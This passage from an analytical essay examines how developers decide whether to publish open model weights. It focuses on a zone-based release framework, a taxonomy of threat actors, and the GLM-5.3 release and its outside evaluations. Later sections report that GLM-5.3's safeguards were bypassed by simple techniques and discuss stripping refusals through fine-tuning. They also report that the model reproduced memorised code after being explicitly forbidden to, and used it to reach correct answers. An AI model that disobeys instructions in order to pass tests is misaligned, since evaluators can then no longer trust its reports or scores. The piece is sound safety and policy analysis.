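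The standard also has to specify which attacker the filter should stop. When OpenAI attacked gpt-oss, it assumed a budget in the millions of dollars. An attacker with that budget could easily afford $100 of computing, and even $50,000 for data would be a small part of the total. The same filter could be a barrier to a lone novice until a more capable group shares its work. A developer should therefore state beforehand how much retraining, and with what data, its safeguard has to survive.

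Technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute rate data curation among the most important ways to reduce the risk of an open release, and audits with full model access among the most important ways to measure that risk. Developers need both, because a failure in data filtering can go unnoticed until someone tests the finished model.

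## From test result to release decision

When testing ends, a developer has a set of scores and an estimate of what later fine-tuning could add, and must still decide whether to publish the weights. Tse and colleagues offer one of the most detailed guides to that decision in the framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026. Z.ai had faced the decision three months earlier with GLM-5.3, which scored far higher on hacking tests than GLM-5.2. The framework did not exist then, but it cites the GLM-5.3 release as an example of its approach, so it is fair to judge the release by it.

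### Why the limit is lower for published weights

Tse and colleagues argue that an ability should count as dangerous at a lower measured level when the weights are public. A hosted model's filters, account checks and monitoring reduce the risk. Publishing the weights removes those protections and gives every kind of user access at once.

A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Say that 1,000 people try to use a hosted model for a certain attack. The safeguards stop 95% of them, and each of the remaining 50 has a 2% chance of success, so the developer should expect one successful attack. If the same 1,000 people have the weights, all of them can try, and a success rate of only 0.1% gives the same expected harm. If safeguards stop a share *b* of attempts, the success rates that carry equal risk are related by

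$$p_{\text{open}} = (1-b)\,p_{\text{hosted}}$$

In this example, the limit for the open model is a twentieth of the limit for the hosted one. If the safeguards stopped only half of the attempts, the open model's limit would be half of the hosted model's. The right reduction therefore depends on what share of attempts the hosted safeguards stop, which few developers have measured well. The formula probably understates the difference, because more people would try if nobody could close their accounts.

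The framework also changes what a developer measures. A developer can judge a hosted model as it will run, with its refusals and monitoring in place, but should judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get from the weights through fine-tuning. A developer that tests only the released version needs to set its limit lower to allow for this. One that has tested a maliciously fine-tuned version has already made part of this adjustment, but still has to consider the missing filters and the larger number of attackers.

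### Four factors and three zones

Tse and colleagues set the margin of safety by considering four factors together. The deployment environment is where and how people run the model, including any rules and oversight there. The threat source is whoever or whatever could trigger the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or a fault in the model itself. Enabling capability is what the model can do without additional safeguards, especially "bottleneck" abilities that determine whether an attack can succeed. Societal resilience is a society's ability to withstand and recover from the harm, for example by repairing software quickly or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

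A model crosses the threshold when its capability, the threat source and the environment together create more risk than existing resilience can absorb, so its classification can change as defences improve.

Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but published weights reach every society on the same day. A cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared places where an attack could do serious harm. The framework includes no method for doing this, or for weighing a well-defended country against a poorly defended one.

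The result of the analysis puts a model in one of three zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others strip of refusals or fine-tune for harm | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for effects through feedback channels |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take protective measures | Restricts access or widens it in stages |
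| Red | The model crosses a red line, meaning an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

The red lines come from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which covers dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also has "yellow lines", early warnings that call for stronger protection.

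The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open models because, as Tse and colleagues recognise, identity checks and filters stop working once the weights are public. They therefore suggest giving access to vetted researchers and auditors, letting approved users download the weights, or hosting the model while the developer decides whether to publish the weights. Approved downloads are riskier than the other two options because a single user can make the weights public by posting them online.

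If a developer finds after publication that its model belongs in the red zone, it cannot suspend anything. The framework then relies on others in the wider ecosystem to respond, such as by removing copies from hosting sites and strengthening defences.

Under the framework, a developer should also retest the affected parts of a system after any material change to its training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools, agent abilities or release mode. GLM-5.3 would have met at least two of these conditions, because its post-training differed from GLM-5.2's and its release mode changed when Z.ai moved from controlled access to published weights. Developers should not apply results from a hosted service with its filters on to weights released without those filters.

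All these triggers depend on changes the developer makes or knows about. If a stranger builds better software for running the model, none of them requires a new test. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect ways to notice such changes, including watching for abuse of the developer's hosted version and examining modified copies on public sites. Those methods can inform the developer's next decision, but they will miss most private use.

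### What the framework settles in advance

A fixed standard sets the measure, the limit and the consequence before testing. The framework defines the consequence fairly well for the green and red zones, but offers several options for the yellow zone. It also gives considerable guidance on the measure, including that developers should treat worst-case testing with fine-tuning as a necessary step and that auditors need full access to the weights and the model's internal workings.

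The framework sets no numerical limit of its own. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of the four factors instead of a separate test for each. They do not say how much lower the limit for an open model should be, how much resilience offsets a given level of capability, or what level of remaining risk is "broadly acceptable". Two reviewers with the same results could therefore put a model in different zones.

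GLM-5.3 shows how easily this could happen. Tse and colleagues base the level of scrutiny on how a model's ability compares with that of the best closed models. They call for the most intensive evaluation and a third-party audit if the model exceeds them, standardised evaluation if it equals them, and only lighter measures if it is well below them. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that, according to Z.ai, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests identifying software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into working attacks, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. In a test with a six-hour limit, it completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. GLM-5.3 is therefore slightly above the best closed models at identifying flaws but far below them at turning flaws into attacks.

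The comparison with closed models also doesn't show how much the release of GLM-5.3 changed what people could download. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which CAISI had found stronger than GLM-5.2, scored only 32% on ExploitBench. DeepSeek's later policy would have treated GLM-5.3 more strictly, because it requires further analysis and approval for any model that reaches the level of the strongest open model.

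Leaving out the numbers is defensible because the framework is for many developers and covers several kinds of danger, and a figure for one benchmark would soon be out of date. A developer could still add its own figures by using the framework to choose the measures, writing down a limit for each danger before testing, and asking an outsider to keep a dated copy. Unless developers do this, the framework works mostly as a result-based standard, since the people who see the scores also decide what they mean.

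The green zone is stricter than the rest of the framework might suggest, because the remaining risk has to be acceptable for "uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned variants" as well as for the published model. A developer would need some evidence about modified versions to meet that condition, and pointing to refusals would not be enough. If developers applied this requirement literally, it would constrain releases more than the four factors do.

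### Whom a test should represent

Evidence about modified versions of a model depends on who is assumed to be modifying them. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or describe them inconsistently. Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker before the evaluation begins, much as medical researchers file an analysis plan before a drug trial. The taxonomy has six attributes, each with levels based on research into terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity.

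The two invented attackers below show how the attributes could be used to plan a test of hacking ability.

| Attribute | Small criminal group | State-backed team |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Can run published tools but not retrain a large model | Can run large-scale reinforcement learning |
| Prior domain knowledge | Some experience of break-ins | Specialists in browsers and operating systems |
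| Organisational capacity | Three people | Several coordinated departments |
| Operational infrastructure | Rented servers | Its own data centre |
| Financial capacity | $20,000 | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Time horizon | Six weeks | Several years |

To represent the criminal group, testers could remove the model's refusals, connect it to freely available tools and stop after spending $20,000. They would learn very little from this about the state-backed team, which could train the model for months on its own exercises. If a developer reports only that "attackers" failed, readers can't tell which kind of attacker the result applies to.

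The kind of test also implies a kind of attacker. Developers mostly use automated tests, attempts by experts, and uplift trials, which compare how well people do with and without the model. An uplift trial with biology students gives evidence about novices, but not about what an experienced virologist could do. Zhang gives an example in which a developer specified the attackers its finding concerned. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that even extensive testing had not let it confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

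How long an attacker has is particularly important when weights are published, because someone who has downloaded them can wait for better tools and try again, while misuse of a hosted model can last only until the company notices or retires the model. A developer that assumes an attacker will have only the same two weeks as its own testers therefore leaves out one of the main dangers of publishing.

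Zhang leaves acceptable levels of risk and policies on staged release for later work. The taxonomy can show that a model passed a test meant to represent one group and failed a test meant to represent another, but someone still has to decide which result should determine the release. For a model that anyone can download and repost, the result for the more capable group usually matters more, because that group's work can reach everyone else.

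### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. It said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing its security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. Until then, selected security partners would use the model in controlled settings. This was a staged release, in which the developer widens access in steps and leaves the irreversible step, publishing the weights, until last.

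In its announcement, which traeai quotes, Z.ai justified the delay by saying that the model's abilities could help defenders find and repair weaknesses sooner but also created "clear dual-use risks". Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. He took it as a sign that open-weight risk management in China was becoming more sophisticated. The precedent he describes is real, though his praise is not entirely that of an outsider, because Concordia AI later wrote the framework with Z.ai.

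Z.ai also said it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Baptista and Chen report a "trusted access" programme that would reserve the riskiest security functions for people Z.ai had verified.

Most of this applies only to Z.ai's own service, not to downloaded weights, though verification can still protect special tools that run on Z.ai's servers. Axios reported on the day of the announcement that Z.ai accepted it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

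The company said more about how the model had helped defenders. *ChinaTechNews' Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals (2026)* reports that Z.ai worked with researchers at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security companies including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Together they found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 major software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS.

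In these trials, GLM-5.3 helped test other companies' software. ChinaTechNews calls them red-teaming, a term for deliberate attacks that test a system's defences, but they didn't test the model's own defences. They show that GLM-5.3 could find serious flaws. That ability makes it useful to defenders and is also the reason for concern about publishing it. The trials don't show how the model behaves when somebody removes its refusals, or what further training could add. The results were ready by the time of the announcement, so they cannot have come from the two weeks that followed.

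Much less is known about those two weeks. Tse and colleagues were well placed to describe them, since three of the framework's contributors work at Z.ai. They write only that Z.ai published the weights once safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. They cite Z.ai's statement of August 14, which came before the evaluation had finished. They do not say what the partners found, which attackers the partners had in mind, or whether the partners retrained the model.

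It is also unclear whether any result could have stopped publication. Z.ai promised to publish after completing its assessments, not only if the model passed them. Its reported statements include no score or finding that would have made it keep the weights private. The company might well have changed its mind if a partner had discovered something dramatic, but it had already given the public an approximate date, so withholding the model would have meant breaking a promise to customers.

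Z.ai published the weights around August 28, though accounts differ on the exact day. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company used the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model with almost no conditions.

Under the framework that Z.ai later helped to write, only models in the green zone should be fully published. To meet that standard, Z.ai would have had to judge that GLM-5.3 posed a broadly acceptable risk even after malicious fine-tuning. It may have done so privately. But the initial restrictions look like those suited to a yellow-zone model, and no public evidence explains why the model would have qualified as green two weeks later.

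### What outsiders found

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, about three weeks after the weights became public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to have the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model.

Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which published their own assessment on September 29. In their tests, 50 of GLM-5.3's 410 attempts to build an exploit succeeded, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. A difference of six could easily be due to chance. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April because of its ability to build exploits, and a model with nearly the same ability was now free to download.

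They also found that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

The finding about safeguards matters mainly for misuse by people with little skill, since a capable team could have removed even very good refusals. Improving the refusals would have made casual misuse harder, and two weeks was perhaps enough time to do it.

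Japan's AI Safety Institute had more trouble measuring GLM-5.3. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the institute's test on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model submits attack code to a tool that runs it and awards up to 16 points. In the first run GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, while its weaker predecessor averaged 2.80.

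The institute's staff found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had not called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that controlled how the test software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it. In the second run, GLM-5.3 submitted work on every task and averaged 8.34 points. GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37 with the new settings, and Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 5.22.

| Tester | How the test was run | GLM-5.3's average, out of 16 |
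|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute, first run | One attempt per task, most never submitted for scoring | 0.61 |
| Japan's institute, second run | One attempt per task, corrected settings | 8.34 |
| Z.ai | The developer's own test | About 8.7 |
| CAISI | Best of three attempts per task | About 9.8 |

GLM-5.3 scored only 3.8% of the available points in the first run. Under the hypothetical 50% limit used earlier for ExploitBench, it would have passed even with a 45-point margin added to its score. No sensible margin for future fine-tuning can make up for a test that failed to measure what the model could already do.

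The institute, which had no product to launch, noticed the mistake because the score was lower than expected. A developer eager to publish has less reason to question a reassuringly low score. A release standard should therefore require testers to read the logs when a score is surprisingly low, and to confirm that the model attempted the tasks, before anyone uses the score to justify publication.

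In the corrected run, GLM-5.3 reached the most serious level of attack on eight tasks, and on seven of those it ran code of its own choice. GLM-5.2 never reached that level, and Opus 4.8 reached it once. 日本時事新聞 reports an estimated cost of $679 for GLM-5.3's whole run. At that price, the hypothetical criminal group with $20,000 could afford to run all 41 tasks 29 times.

The institute cautioned that it tested Chrome's V8 engine alone, without the browser's other protections, so running code there does not amount to taking over a computer. It added that the flaws were already known and that the model may have seen solutions during training. It also warned against underestimating the model, because people who have the weights can change the tools and methods, and an ability that does not appear in one test may appear in another.

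Such findings go out of date quickly. On October 2, the institute reported that advanced exploit-writing ability had spread to open models only to a limited extent. It based this on GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3 had been public for about a month. Four weeks later, it published the new result.

The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the 13 scenarios were based on real incidents and that each required a chain of dependent steps through a simulated network. The model completed three at least once. No open-weight model had done better in Irregular's tests, although AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that it still trailed the leading models. Irregular used Z.ai's official release, which refused none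 of the tasks, so it did not need to fine-tune the model first.

Irregular also examined how the model found flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, code that the model remembered from training had helped. When Irregular explicitly prohibited the model from reproducing code from memory, the model repeatedly did so anyway and used that code to reach correct answers.

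This makes the score a less reliable measure of whether GLM-5.3 can find new flaws. A model that has memorized the original code can detect a change without identifying why it is dangerous. The 2,436 flaws that Z.ai and its partners reported are better evidence of discovery, if outsiders confirm them. Recall is still useful to an attacker whose target has not installed an old patch, so a developer should report recall and discovery separately instead of discarding the memorized answers.

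### The dispute over publishing it

Competitors objected soon after the announcement. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on August 17 about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art. Anthropic's assessment added support for his concern.

Z.ai presented the release as a help to defenders. According to Axios, it argued that an open world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield". It offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and pointed out that companies with closed models seldom choose small security teams or free-software developers as partners. The best example supporting its argument is Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 when it was hacked and American models refused to help.

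Yet much of the defensive benefit came before anyone published the weights. Z.ai's partners found the 2,436 flaws with restricted access. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations Anthropic admitted to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, also without public weights. Publishing the weights helps defenders who were not invited to such programmes and those who cannot send confidential code to another company. These benefits are real, but the flaw counts from the restricted programmes are not evidence of them.

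In October, Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who had earlier argued that another model would soon match GLM-5.3 anyway, replied to the critics that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Some warnings had suggested that harm would follow quickly, and the lack of such attributions counts against the idea that publishing such a model immediately leads to a wave of spectacular attacks.

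The lack of publicly attributed attacks is weaker evidence that nobody has used GLM-5.3 for serious harm. A developer has no record of what people do with downloaded weights, and victims usually see only the attacker's actions, not which model the attacker used. If investigators could identify the model in one attack out of ten, there would still be a 59% chance that none of five serious attacks with GLM-5.3 had been publicly attributed to it (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Two months is also a short time for attackers to adopt a new tool and for victims to discover and investigate an intrusion.

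Attackers were already using other open systems. Axios mentions that in the week of Z.ai's announcement, before GLM-5.3's weights were public, researchers at the security company Dream reported finding open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The Japanese institute's report of October 30 refers to attackers who ran an open-weight model on cloud machines they had taken over. 日本時事新聞 does not identify the model, so this case neither supports nor refutes Lambert.

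Almost everyone in the argument has something to gain. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and a free model with similar abilities threatens that business. Z.ai wants developers to adopt its models and buy its hosted services, and its security partners can use what they learn in their own products. Irregular's business is testing models for such dangers. Lambert doesn't compete with these companies in the same way, but he has long advocated open models. CAISI and the Japanese institute have no model to sell, though CAISI belongs to a government that sees Chinese AI as a rival.

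These interests are a reason to look for results that parties with different goals agree on. Z.ai, CAISI and the Japanese institute obtained broadly similar scores on ExploitBench, and Anthropic also found a large gain in ability. The model's capability is therefore not seriously in doubt. The parties dispute how much harm will follow, which no benchmark measures.

### What a two-week delay can achieve

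Two weeks is enough time for testers to remove a model's refusals, repeat the main tests and correct an obvious fault of the kind the Japanese institute found. In that time, partners can privately warn the makers of the most exposed software, and the developer can finish its documentation. The developer can still decide against publishing if the tests reveal something it had missed.

Z.ai's delay contained about ten business days, which is a short time for a serious attempt at malicious fine-tuning. When OpenAI asked outsiders to comment on its plans for gpt-oss, it wanted suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. Z.ai may have attempted this fine-tuning before August 14, but then the results should have been available to publish.

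Repairing software takes longer still. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it, and customers then have to install the fix. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines received the fix every four weeks, 71% would still be exposed after two weeks and about 1% after six months. Z.ai's partners had more than 2,000 flaws to report, many in software that runs on millions of devices.

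The two-week delay was also short compared with the time defenders already had, so if the world was unprepared in mid-August, it was nearly as unprepared at the end of the month. The UK's AISI had estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, so two more weeks added roughly 7% to 12% to the time available to prepare. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview in April gave its partners more than four months before GLM-5.3's weights appeared.

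Two weeks of use by trusted partners without incident cannot show how criminals will use a model, because the partners have no criminal intent and are supervised. Public hosted access would reveal more about misuse if it lasted long enough for people to attempt it and for the developer to detect it.

A delay becomes part of a release standard when the developer states what would extend it. Z.ai could have promised to publish the weights only once two conditions were met. First, a retrained version would have to stay below a stated score. Second, the makers of the affected software would have to release fixes for, say, 90% of the most serious flaws, and customers would need to have had 30 days to install them. If either condition failed, the model would have remained a hosted service. Outsiders could then have checked whether Z.ai kept its promise.

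Z.ai might have lost most of the attention it gained by publishing first if it had waited three months for repairs. It had a strong lead among open models in August, but Moonshot published the weights of the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Unless its competitors accept similar conditions, a company in that position will find it much easier to promise to wait two weeks before publishing than to promise to wait until its model achieves a particular test result.
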